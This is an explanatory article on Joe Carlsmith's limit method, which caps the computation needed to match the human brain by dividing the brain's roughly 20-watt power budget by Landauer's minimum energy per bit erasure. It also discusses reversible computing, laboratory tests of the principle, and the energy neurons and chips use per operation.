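# Carlsmith's limit method: bounding the brain's computation with Landauer's principle

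## The question and the calculation

The limit method is an attempt to cap the computing power needed to match the human brain. It combines the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, with the least heat that thermodynamics allows for erasing one bit of information. Joe Carlsmith set it out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote as a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The cap comes to about 7e21 FLOP/s (7 followed by 21 zeros). Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than this, although he does not think the number follows from physics alone.

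### What Carlsmith asked

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer performs each second. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith wanted to find a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. He defines a task purely by its inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the machine would be conscious or work anything like a brain. One example is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as an average referee's. He also assumes enough memory and communication bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, so his figures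 alone aren't enough to identify which actual computers could perform these tasks.

Open Philanthropy makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI and wanted to know when such AI might arrive. Older forecasts, notably by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, focused on when computer hardware would become "equivalent" to the brain, though both men recognised that hardware also needs software. In machine learning, training produces the software, and training a system means running it many times. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, and training it took about 1e19 FLOP. The compute needed to create a system therefore depends partly on the compute needed to run it, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra needed an estimate of the second figure for her own forecast.

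Showing that an amount of computation is enough doesn't show that it is the minimum needed. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and only one such bridge exists. If you count its bricks and get 100,000, you know that 100,000 is enough, but not how few a better engineer would need. Similarly, an amount of computation estimated from the brain may be enough but still far above the minimum, which depends on how efficient an algorithm can be.

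The question is also not how many FLOP/s the brain itself performs. Carlsmith considered a range of definitions of that quantity in an appendix and found none of them particularly satisfying. A synapse that raises or lowers a neuron's voltage may be doing something like addition, but other processes in the brain may have no counterpart in basic arithmetic, and the number of FLOPs needed to imitate them depends on how much detail the imitation must keep. The same problem arises with well-understood machines, since simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take many more FLOP/s than the 1e14 the chip performs.

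He used four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s it takes to model neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce the brain's abilities.
- The functional method takes an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain and scales up.
- The limit method derives a cap from the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle.
- The communication method infers computing capacity from how fast the brain moves information around.

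The limit method has the advantage of requiring little neuroscience. In 2020, researchers could not yet simulate the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, so that it behaved like the real worm across a wide range of contexts. Any estimate that depends on knowing which details of a neuron matter is limited by this gap in understanding. The limit method instead uses the brain's power consumption, which is much easier to measure.

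### Which physical limit

The argument converts the brain's power use in watts into a limit on bit erasures per second, and then into a limit on FLOP/s. Other physical limits on computing can be far too loose to help. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could compute if its entire mass served as energy for computing. The formula is 2mc²/πħ, where m is the mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant, and it gives 5.4e50 operations per second. A brain has a mass of roughly 1.5 kilograms and a volume of roughly 1.5 litres, so its limit is of the same order. No serious proposal about the brain comes near it. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that even an emulation that tracked the random behaviour of single molecules would need 1e43 FLOP/s, and Lloyd's limit is some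 fifty million times higher.

Landauer's principle leads to a much lower number because it takes the brain's actual power and temperature as given.

### Landauer's principle

Rolf Landauer published the principle in 1961. If a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, resetting it to 0, whatever it held, reduces its possible states from two to one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. The reset therefore lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero.

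The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so something else has to gain at least as much. Carlsmith splits the total into three parts:

total entropy = entropy of the logical states + entropy of the rest of the computer + entropy of the surroundings

For a while, the middle term can increase to compensate. A computer or brain has many atoms whose exact arrangement stores no information, and these can absorb some entropy. But their capacity is finite, so a device that keeps erasing bits must eventually release entropy into its surroundings.

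The last step is to convert entropy into energy, using temperature as the conversion rate. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes Landauer's principle as little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature. Physicists define temperature as the energy a system must take in per unit of entropy it gains. Adding k ln 2 of entropy to surroundings at absolute temperature T therefore requires transferring kT ln 2 of energy to them as heat. Landauer's principle follows, which is that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 into the surroundings. The derivation is the same whether the bit is stored in a transistor or a protein.

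An operation can also erase a fractional number of bits. *Quantifying Irreversible Information Loss in Digital Circuits* (Hänninen, Lent and Snider, 2014) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the four possible input pairs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information. The output is 0 in three of the four cases, so it carries only 0.811 bits. On average the gate loses the difference, 1.189 bits, and must give off at least 1.189 times kT ln 2 of heat. If you can always work out an operation's input from its output, the operation loses no information and the principle sets no minimum. Carlsmith similarly counts erasures as falls in the entropy of a system's logical states.

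### From watts to erasures

The brain runs at about 310 kelvin, or 37 °C. The arithmetic is then short:

kT ln 2 = 1.38e-23 J/K × 310 K × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules per bit

20 joules per second ÷ 3e-21 joules per bit ≈ 7e21 bits per second

The 20 watts is the least certain of the inputs, and it is on the high side. The endnotes to the Open Philanthropy report collect the estimates. A calculation from metabolic rate per kilogram gives 14.6 watts, and one from the brain's oxygen uptake gives about 12. The common rule that the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy gives 16 or 20, depending on whether the body uses 80 watts or 100. Carlsmith summarises the range as 10 to 20 watts and uses 20, which is the safe choice for an upper bound.

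Part of that power is not used for signalling. Cells also spend energy on making proteins and lipids, rearranging their internal skeletons, and compensating for protons that leak across mitochondrial membranes. Rough estimates put this housekeeping at 40% of energy use in the whole brain and 25% in the grey matter of the cortex. Both figures are shaky. The physiologists who cite the 40% call it "quite uncertain", and the 25% was an assumption in the energy budget it comes from. Some of the signalling energy also goes to moving information rather than computing with it. Carlsmith subtracts none of this. Subtracting 40% would leave 12 watts, or about 4e21 erasures per second. The same subtraction from 10 watts would leave about 2e21. Neither correction matters much for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

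*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, also from 2020, makes a similar but narrower calculation. It counts only the 3.66 watts available for electrical spiking in the cortex and divides that power by the same minimum energy per bit. The result is 1.2e21 elementary operations per second, about a sixth of Carlsmith's figure, and the difference comes entirely from the smaller power.

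The calculation uses a temperature of 310 kelvin because, Riedel argues, entropy has to leave the brain through the skull and the blood, which are at about that temperature. Erasure takes less energy in cooler surroundings, and the air around a person's head is usually cooler. But to use a colder place outside the body, the brain would have to do something very exotic, such as exchange energy with it by electromagnetic waves. A cold spot inside the brain would not help either, because it would soon warm up. Using an air temperature of 290 kelvin would raise the ceiling by only 7%.

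Carlsmith also discussed the division with David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). Wolpert accepted it as a back-of-the-envelope bound on the brain's erasures, good enough for a popular science magazine but not for a physics journal. Landauer's principle applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a computation, but the brain constantly takes in new inputs and runs many computations at once, and its overall entropy hardly changes. Its bits may also be correlated over long distances, and it contains more than one heat bath. The simple division holds for a toy brain that computes one thing after another, with fresh input restoring the entropy before each step. Wolpert thought a better bound would take a large research project.

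### An earlier figure

Carlsmith knew of only two earlier attempts to bound the brain's computation in this way. In one of them, De Castro (2013) put the limit at about 1e23 operations per second for the parts of the brain that make rapid, automatic inferences. At 3e-21 joules each, that many operations would require 300 watts, far more than a brain consumes.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, was responding to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg instead asked what the brain's energy use implies about its computing. He divided the same 20 watts as Carlsmith by a Landauer limit of 1.3e-21 joules and got 1.6e22 irreversible operations per second, a little over twice Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith wrote that he was not sure why the two figures differed. The most likely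 explanation is that Sandberg used the wrong logarithm. He states the formula correctly as kT ln 2, but multiplying kT at 310 kelvin by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693) gives his 1.3e-21 joules.

A factor of two, though small next to numbers of this size, affects a comparison that Sandberg went on to make. He divided his total among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, which allowed 20 million operations per second at every synapse. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a detailed standard model of the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, take about 1.2 million FLOP/s to simulate for one small compartment of a cell. Treating each synapse as one compartment, Sandberg found that the Landauer limit was only about 17 times the computation the simulation needs. With the natural logarithm, the ratio falls to 7. Sandberg remarked that a simulation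 that erased a few digits at each operation would reach the limit immediately, and on the corrected figure 8 bits per operation would be enough.

### From erasures to FLOP/s

The number of FLOPs an ordinary computer can perform with 7e21 bit erasures depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. Adding 58 and 23 gives 81, for example, but you can't recover the original two numbers from 81 alone. An operation that takes in two n-bit numbers and keeps only an n-bit result erases at least n bits. For 8-bit numbers, that is at least 8 erasures per FLOP, which gives a maximum of about 9e20 FLOPs. Carlsmith rounds this to 1e21.

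Real circuits lose much more, because they also discard the intermediate results. *Irreversible bit erasures in binary multipliers* (Hänninen, Takala and Lent, 2011) estimates the losses for several multiplier designs. Carlsmith uses the figure for the most efficient one, the array multiplier, which erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 128 bits for 4-bit numbers and 512 for 8-bit numbers.

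A chip that some of the same engineers built suggests that 8n², if anything, underestimates how many bits existing hardware erases. In *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013) counted about 140 gates in their 4-bit multiplier that lose up to two bits each, for a total of up to about 280 erasures per multiplication. The theoretical minimum is 5, because 31 different pairs of 4-bit numbers have a product of zero, and it takes five bits to tell 31 cases apart. Conventional chips erase even more, roughly one bit every time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit digital multiplication involves around 3,000 transistors.

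Carlsmith's three ceilings follow from three assumptions about the bits that go with each FLOP, all at 20 watts and 310 kelvin:

| Assumption | Bits erased per FLOP | Ceiling (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Each required FLOP goes with at least one erasure | 1 | 7e21 |
| 8-bit operations that lose only their inputs | 8 | about 1e21 |
| 8-bit multiplications in a digital array multiplier | 512 | about 1e19 |

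The two lower figures are for an idealised computer that runs on the brain's power and dissipates no more energy than Landauer's minimum. They would apply to the brain only if it did arithmetic the same way, and Carlsmith does not think a robust bound should assume that. Another reason he gives the 1e19 figure little weight is that an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with four to eight transistors.

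The 7e21 ceiling rests on a weaker assumption, that replicating what the brain does with one erasure never takes more than one FLOP. Landauer's principle limits the number of erasures but not the number of FLOPs needed to replicate each one's work, because a long and complicated computation can in principle erase almost nothing.

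## Theory: does useful computation have to erase bits?

Carlsmith's upper bound fails if Landauer's principle is false, or if the brain does more useful computation per erased bit than a computer does per FLOP. Laboratory tests since 2012 have supported the principle. Establishing how much computation the brain does per erased bit is much harder, because some computations can, in theory, take a great many steps while erasing almost no bits.

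### Objections to Landauer's principle

In 2003, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett answered the principle's critics in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. Some thought it meaningless to connect heat, a physical quantity, with logical reversibility, a mathematical property. Bennett replied that a computer is a mechanism that obeys physical laws, so physicists can reasonably ask how the heat it produces depends on the computation it performs.

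Other critics argued that every operation dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, whether or not it erases anything. Bennett pointed to detailed models of machines that dissipate less. In one, by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, hard spheres collide along paths that correspond to the steps of a computation, and no energy turns into heat. In others, random thermal motion carries the machine through its steps, and the energy dissipated per step approaches zero as the machine slows down. If these critics had been right, Carlsmith's argument would be stronger, because the minimum would apply to all of the brain's operations and not just its erasures.

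The ceiling would be in doubt only if a device could erase bits without dissipating energy. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton described a program that seems to do this. It controls a Szilard engine, a box containing a single gas molecule. The program inserts a partition, records which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition away, which turns heat into work. If the record is "right", the program then changes it to "left". If the record is already "left", the program leaves it alone. Each branch handles a known value, so the program does not appear to erase anything, and the engine would return to its starting state having broken the second law of thermodynamics. Earman and Norton concluded that recording the molecule's position must dissipate energy. Bennett instead placed the dissipation at the end of the program, where both branches jump to the same first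 instruction. This jump erases information because it merges two possible states of the machine into one.

Bennett saw more merit in another of Earman and Norton's objections, that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics. He agreed that the principle is in a sense a restatement of that law. This does not weaken the limit method, since nobody proposes that brains violate the second law.

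Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, still dismisses the field's successes as "tendentious relabeling of mundane thermodynamics". Norton (2013) argued that molecular-scale devices can overcome thermal fluctuations only by creating much more entropy than k ln 2. If so, the brain has enough energy for fewer molecular-scale steps than Carlsmith allowed. Jordan and Manikandan (2019) replied to Norton that Landauer's principle is easy to derive from basic physics and agrees with experiment. The philosopher of physics David Wallace told Carlsmith that most physicists accept it.

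### Laboratory tests

The first direct test of Landauer's principle appeared in 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe it in full in *Information and thermodynamics*. They trapped a silica bead two micrometres wide in water, using a laser that switched rapidly between two spots. The bead could sit at either spot, so its position stored one bit. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the energy barrier between the spots from over 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards the left spot, and raised the barrier again. The bead nearly always ended up on the left, wherever it had started.

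The more slowly they did this, the less heat the bead gave off. They fitted the average heat to the formula A + B/τ, where τ is the time spent dragging. A, the heat for an infinitely slow erasure, came to 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.693 kT. Some individual runs gave off less than the minimum, which the principle allows because it limits only the average. The experiment had two weaknesses: the average covered only the runs in which the erasure worked, and the team used simulations to estimate the heat from changing the barrier, at about a tenth of the bound.

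Other groups have since tested the principle with different memories, including electrical circuits and nanomagnets. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) avoided measuring the tiny amounts of heat directly, and *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) found that a modified version holds for a single trapped ion. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues erased no bits and instead tested a broader relation between entropy and energy in two ultracold clouds of rubidium atoms. Their measurements matched the theory.

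A few experiments have erased a bit using less than kT ln 2 of work. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes one whose memory had two unequal wells. This doesn't contradict the principle, because the kT ln 2 figure assumes two equivalent and equally likely states. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, used a different method to erase a bit with 78% of the bound. Their memory was a tiny vibrating cantilever, and an electronic controller created the two wells by switching an electrical force whenever the cantilever crossed the middle. When the controller switched slightly late, it drew energy out of the cantilever and cooled it, which reduced the work needed for erasure. But to switch late, the controller had to store which side the cantilever had come from, and the measured work did not include the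 energy needed for that storage. Dago and Bellon conclude that the bound still holds. A brain has no outside controller to supply such energy, since everything in it runs on the same 20 watts.

The newest experiment looks at speed. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a similar cantilever, which vibrated about 1,090 times a second. For slow erasures by a simple method, the work was close to

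kT × (0.69 + 4.2/n)

where n is the number of vibrations the erasure lasts. An erasure lasting ten vibrations, about 9 milliseconds, therefore costs about 1.1 kT. When the erasure is too fast for the cantilever to pass its heat to the air, the formula no longer applies. With very little friction, even an ideal fast erasure costs an average of kT instead of 0.69 kT. Carlsmith's 7e21 erasures per second assumes that the brain pays the slow-motion price for every one of them, so on this point it is generous.

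### What the newer physics adds

Landauer's original formula covers one bit, two equally likely states and a single surrounding temperature. Stochastic thermodynamics, a field that has developed over the past few decades, handles systems that change quickly and are far from equilibrium. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, set out what it implies for computers. For a system at one temperature, their central equation becomes

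heat given off = kT × (fall in entropy + entropy production)

with entropy in units of k. The fall in entropy is Landauer's part, ln 2 for a random bit. Entropy production is the waste on top, and it can never be negative.

Speed is one source of waste. Under certain conditions, entropy production is at least D²/2A, where D is the sum of the sizes of the changes in the states' probabilities, and A is the average number of jumps between states. When a random bit becomes a definite 0, one probability rises by a half and the other falls by a half, so D is 1. If the memory jumps only once on average, the waste is at least 0.5 kT. If there is time for an average of a hundred jumps back and forth, the minimum drops to 0.005 kT.

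Precision also requires energy. For any net flow in a system running steadily, such as the steps of a molecular motor, entropy production is at least twice the square of the flow's average divided by its variance. Limiting random variation to 10% of the average takes at least 200 kT, and limiting it to 1% takes at least 20,000 kT.

Erasing correlated bits separately also takes more energy than Landauer's minimum. Suppose two bits are random but always equal. Together they hold one bit of entropy, but a device that erases them separately uses at least the minimum energy for erasing two. Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers because effects like these put it far below their actual energy use. The bound still works as a ceiling on the brain's erasures, because using more than the minimum energy for each one leaves enough for fewer of them.

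They also note that the brain's overall entropy hardly changes, a more awkward point for Carlsmith that Wolpert had already raised with him. The minimum heat for a system in such a steady state is about zero, so a useful limit has to come from the individual steps. But following those steps requires knowing which physical states of the brain count as logical states, and Wolpert and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed way to define which computation a given physical system performs. Wolpert thought a rigorous calculation would take a large research project, but in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said that anyone who thinks the brain needs much more than 1e22 FLOP/s has to respond to the rough version.

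### Why erasures do not measure work

Even a sound limit on erasures caps the brain's FLOP/s only if erasures are a good measure of how much computing it does, and in general they are not. Wallace gave Carlsmith the example of factoring a semiprime, which is the product of two primes, such as 15 (3 × 5). Multiplying the factors gives back the original number, so going from input to output loses no information. In theory, then, factoring requires no erasures, though factoring a large semiprime takes an ordinary computer a great many FLOPs.

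Carlsmith makes the same point with another version of his bridge comparison, in which bricks stand for FLOPs and mortar for erased bits. You know that each brick takes a pound of mortar and that the builders of an older bridge over the river used at most 100,000 pounds. If they built it of brick, 100,000 bricks must be enough. If they built it of steel, you can infer very little from the mortar, because steel that does the work of one brick may need much less than a pound of it. Ordinary computers are like the brick bridge, but nobody knows whether the brain is too.

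### How to compute without erasing

Any computation can avoid erasing its intermediate results if it keeps enough information to undo each step. But the saved information piles up, and clearing it later would take as much energy as erasing it along the way. In the solution Bennett published in 1973, the machine saves its intermediate results, copies the answer to an empty register, and then runs the computation backwards to clear everything except the input and the answer. Bennett (1982) calls the saved results a history file.

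As an example, take a program that squares a number and keeps the last digit. Both 3 and 7 give 9, so the answer alone doesn't tell you the input. A reversible version needs two scratch registers, which start at zero:

| Step | Input | Scratch A | Scratch B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the square of the input to A | 7 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the last digit of A to B | 7 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
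| Add B to the answer | 7 | 49 | 9 | 9 |
| Subtract the last digit of A from B | 7 | 49 | 0 | 9 |
| Subtract the square of the input from A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each step reads one register without changing it and adds to or subtracts from another, so you can always undo the step. At the end, the scratch registers are back at zero and the machine has erased nothing.

This takes roughly twice as many steps as the original program, plus the copying. Memory is the bigger problem, because a program with a million steps needs room for a million intermediate results. One solution is to divide the program into 1,000 segments of 1,000 steps. The machine runs a segment, saves the state it reaches, and runs the segment backwards to clear its history before starting the next one. Reaching the end takes 2 million steps, and clearing the saved states takes another 2 million. The program now takes four times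 as long but needs room for only 1,000 saved states and 1,000 intermediate results.

Bennett studied such trade-offs between time and memory in 1989. Riedel said, in discussions that Open Philanthropy published, that the slowdown is at worst about a factor of two or three. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, was more cautious. He said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) that researchers had done very little work on these overheads. He added that some tasks have none, such as simulating a physical system that is itself reversible.

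Wolpert objects that none of this saves energy if you want to use the machine again. In the example, the machine still holds the 7 and must clear it before taking another number. If every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, that means erasing 3.3 bits. Riedel replies that most interesting computations use much more memory for intermediate results than for inputs and outputs. The 3.3 bits depend on the size of the input and would be the same if the program had a million steps, whereas an ordinary machine would keep erasing bits at every step. Wolpert is right that a reusable computer has to erase something, but the number of bits it has to erase doesn't rise with the number of FLOPs, and the limit method needs it to.

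An experiment showed that a simple reversible operation can take less energy than erasing a bit. In *Logical and thermodynamical reversibility*, Dago and Bellon (2023) flipped a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 by letting a cantilever swing from one side to the other. The flip took 0.34 milliseconds and an average of 0.46 kT of work, less than the 0.69 kT minimum for erasure, and it succeeded in all 2,000 trials. That work went into overcoming friction.

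### The two missing premises

To get from erasures to FLOP/s, Carlsmith needs two further premises:

1. On average, the simplest useful operations in the brain probably erase one bit or more each.
2. On average, a single FLOP can probably reproduce the important part of such an operation.

Together they imply that matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per erasure. The upper bound scales with this ratio, so if each of the brain's operations erased one bit but took 100 FLOPs to replicate, the bound would rise from 7e21 to 7e23 FLOP/s. If each operation took 100 FLOPs and also erased 100 bits, the bound would stay at 7e21 FLOP/s.

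Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it very unlikely that the brain needs many FLOPs per erasure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he said he expected roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system. Computers don't usually perform a long series of complicated operations on one bit, erase it, and then start on the next. He based this on his understanding of what basic operations can do with small amounts of information. He accepted that a system could in principle transform something like an image in complicated ways without erasing anything, but thought this would raise the required compute only by a small factor.

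Riedel gave more specific reasons to expect many erasures. The software people write is full of irreversible steps. Perception also discards a huge amount of information. When a rock flies at your head, trillions of photons carry its position and speed towards your eyes, and your brain has to reduce all of that to a decision to dodge left or right. His last example was factoring, which takes far more operations than the input has bits, so a machine built from irreversible operations would erase a great deal. Wallace used the same task to show that no erasures are necessary. How many bits factoring erases therefore depends on the machine that does it, but the limit method was meant to work without an understanding of the brain's machinery.

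Riedel accepted the inference to FLOP/s provided that the brain's computation is digital or analogue and that a digital computer can simulate it with modest overhead. He would find it "fairly shocking" if this were false. But this condition already includes much of the second premise, because a modest overhead means each of the brain's operations takes few FLOPs. Wolpert warned that emulating the brain, rather than re-implementing its computation, could add substantially to the FLOP/s required, since biochemistry may directly perform operations that are hard to simulate in silicon.

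The size of a FLOP gives the premise some support. Riedel and Frank both suggested that simple logic operations might be a better unit than FLOPs for the brain's computation. An AND gate erases about one bit, while even a 4-bit multiplication erases 128 bits in the most efficient digital design that Hänninen and colleagues compared. If the brain's minimal operations are about as simple as a gate, one FLOP is more than enough to do each one.

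Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that irreversible operations are the natural default. Riedel had pointed out that when a computer wastes thousands of kT on every operation, making its logic reversible isn't worth the trouble. An engineer starting with wasteful parts would have little reason to switch. But in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Christiano said that if useful reversible components were available to evolution, brains might have relied on them from the start.

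Christiano imagined proteins that multiply a list of numbers by a matrix. If the matrix is unitary, meaning that it rotates the list, treated as a vector, without changing the vector's length, the operation is reversible and needs no erasures. He thought such matrices were just as useful for deep learning as any others. An ordinary computer needs about 2 million FLOPs to multiply a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, so a protein that did this without erasing bits would break the ceiling's assumption. Landauer's principle doesn't rule out such a protein. Kaplan did not find unitary matrices a helpful example of what a brain might do.

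Bennett cites the copying of DNA into RNA, a candidate for reversible information processing in biology, and describes its chemical reactions as reversible in practice as well as in principle. Kaplan was surprised by such claims and warned that a process can be easy to undo, like a zip, and still produce a lot of waste heat. Frank thought that chemical reactions close to equilibrium might contribute to cognition using less than kT of energy per operation, though he expected this to add little to the computing needed.

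Christiano did not believe that the brain works like his protein example. He expected physicists, chemists and computer engineers to find it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than one bit per useful FLOP. He argued that this judgement has to rest on how difficult reversible machinery is to build, not on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Carlsmith finds both premises fairly plausible but does not think the algorithmic arguments settle them. They suggest that the brain erases many bits, but not necessarily at least one for every FLOP its work requires. Models of neurons could narrow this gap. If a neuron's membrane voltage carries information, for example, the neuron loses some of it whenever the voltage resets. But Carlsmith sees a risk of circularity, since anyone who already knows how neurons compute can estimate the FLOP/s directly, without Landauer's principle. He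 puts more weight on evidence about the brain's hardware, particularly how much energy its known mechanisms dissipate.

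## Measurement: how much energy brains and computers use per operation

To use the hardware evidence, Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving replaces the premise about erasures with premise (1*), that a minimal useful operation in the brain probably dissipates at least 0.69 kT of heat on average, whether or not it erases a bit. He keeps the other premise, that one FLOP can probably capture what matters about such an operation. As before, at 0.69 kT per operation, the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7e21 operations per second.

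The ceiling therefore fails only if the brain does more than one FLOP's worth of useful work per 0.69 kT of energy. Christiano imagines a protein that does work that would take a computer about 2 million FLOPs, without erasing any information. At 0.69 kT per FLOP, that work corresponds to about 1.4 million kT. ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the brain's usable energy, releases about 25 kT per molecule, so the protein would stay within the ceiling if it used more than about 55,000 ATP molecules. If it used only one, it would do about 55,000 times more work for its energy than the ceiling allows.

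### Spikes and synapses

A spike is the electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its axon. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, or about 6e10 kT of energy. Lennie calculated this figure, rather than measuring it directly, by scaling up an energy budget that David Attwell and Simon Laughlin worked out for a neuron in the rat's cortex. Human neurons use more energy because their axons and dendrites (the branches that receive signals) are about 2.5 times as long and they make more synapses. About half of the energy goes to reversing the currents that the spike sets off in receiving neurons, and a third to sending the pulse along the axon. Most of the rest goes to spreading the pulse through the dendrites and to releasing and recycling neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across a synapse.

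A spike reaches many synapses, and each may do something useful with it, so the 6e10 kT should be divided among them before it is compared with 0.69 kT. Lennie's average neuron makes 17,500 synaptic contacts, which leaves about 3.4 million kT for each, still 5 million times 0.69 kT. A synapse would have to do over 5 million FLOPs' worth of work each time a spike arrived to get more than one FLOP per 0.69 kT.

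The uncertainty in the energy budget is much smaller than a factor of a million. When Lennie set five uncertain quantities to favour low energy use per spike and a large energy supply, the average firing rate that the cortex could sustain rose from 0.16 to 0.94 spikes per second.

You can also check the ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s by dividing it among the brain's synapses. If there are 1e14 to 1e15 of them, each one gets 7 million to 70 million FLOP/s. At Lennie's average firing rate, a synapse receives a spike about once every six seconds, so reaching the ceiling would take 40 million to 400 million FLOPs per spike at each synapse.

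Carlsmith also cites a 1998 study of the blowfly retina by Laughlin and colleagues. They used electrical measurements from retinal cells to estimate how much ATP it takes to transmit a known amount of information. Their estimate was 1e5 to 1e8 kT per bit, depending on the type of cell or synapse. Carlsmith was not sure what "observing" a bit meant in their comparison with the thermodynamic minimum. Their figure also doesn't translate directly into energy per FLOP, because sending a bit is different from computing with it.

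Even very small electrical events in a neuron use more than 0.69 kT. The voltage across a resting neuron's membrane is about 70 millivolts, so a single sodium ion entering the cell dissipates at least 2.6 kT, and neurons use enormous numbers of these ions. In discussions published by Open Philanthropy, Riedel mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. He also said that the nerves that make your leg kick, whose signal is fairly well understood, use far more energy than the signal's information content requires, partly because such a large system needs redundancy.

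### A ceiling in ATP

Counting ATP molecules instead of erasures gives a lower ceiling:

20 joules per second ÷ (25 × 4.3e-21 joules) ≈ 2e20 molecules per second

Lennie's figures provide a check that doesn't use the 20 watts. Brain scans show how fast the human cortex consumes glucose, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP, so the cortex uses 3.4e21 ATP molecules per minute. The cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's consumption, so the whole brain would use about 1.3e20 ATP molecules per second.

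If the brain needs at least one ATP to do the work of a FLOP, 2e20 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano was "very willing to bet" that the brain needs at least 10 ATP for the equivalent of a FLOP. That would make the upper bound 2e19 FLOP/s, about 350 times lower than Carlsmith's.

The figure of 10 is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. A useful event may also take less energy than one ATP provides. A neuron's sodium pump moves three sodium ions out of the cell for each ATP, and each ion can carry current separately when it flows back in. Counting each ion as an operation would triple the one-ATP ceiling to about 6e20, still well below 7e21.

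### Chips

Computers also use far more than 0.69 kT per operation. A V100 performing 1e14 FLOP/s on 300 watts uses 3e-12 joules per FLOP, about 1e9 times 0.69 kT at room temperature. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2.25e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision on about 1,000 watts. It uses 4.4e-13 joules per FLOP, which is about 1.5e8 times 0.69 kT and roughly a seventh of the V100's figure.

One reason the gap is so large is that each FLOP involves thousands of transistor switches. Carlsmith estimated that digital computers use only 1e5 to 1e6 times Landauer's minimum (0.69 kT) per erased bit, a range he read off a chart in one of Frank's talks. This ratio was expected to level off between 1e3 and 1e5. Moving data uses more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 2e-14 joules, or 7 million times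 Landauer's minimum, and fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

The inefficiency of chips is only indirect evidence about brains. Riedel argued that engineers can build special devices that operate near Landauer's limit, as in the laboratory tests, but cannot yet build useful computers that do. He thought it reasonable to guess that evolution hadn't solved such a hard problem either.

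A machine that uses less than 0.69 kT per FLOP needs both reversible logic and hardware that wastes almost no energy. Frank considers the trade-off between energy and speed the biggest obstacle. Christiano described another, which is that a reversible computer can't spend energy to force a component into a known state before using it, as an ordinary computer can. Its computation has to work with whatever state the component is in.

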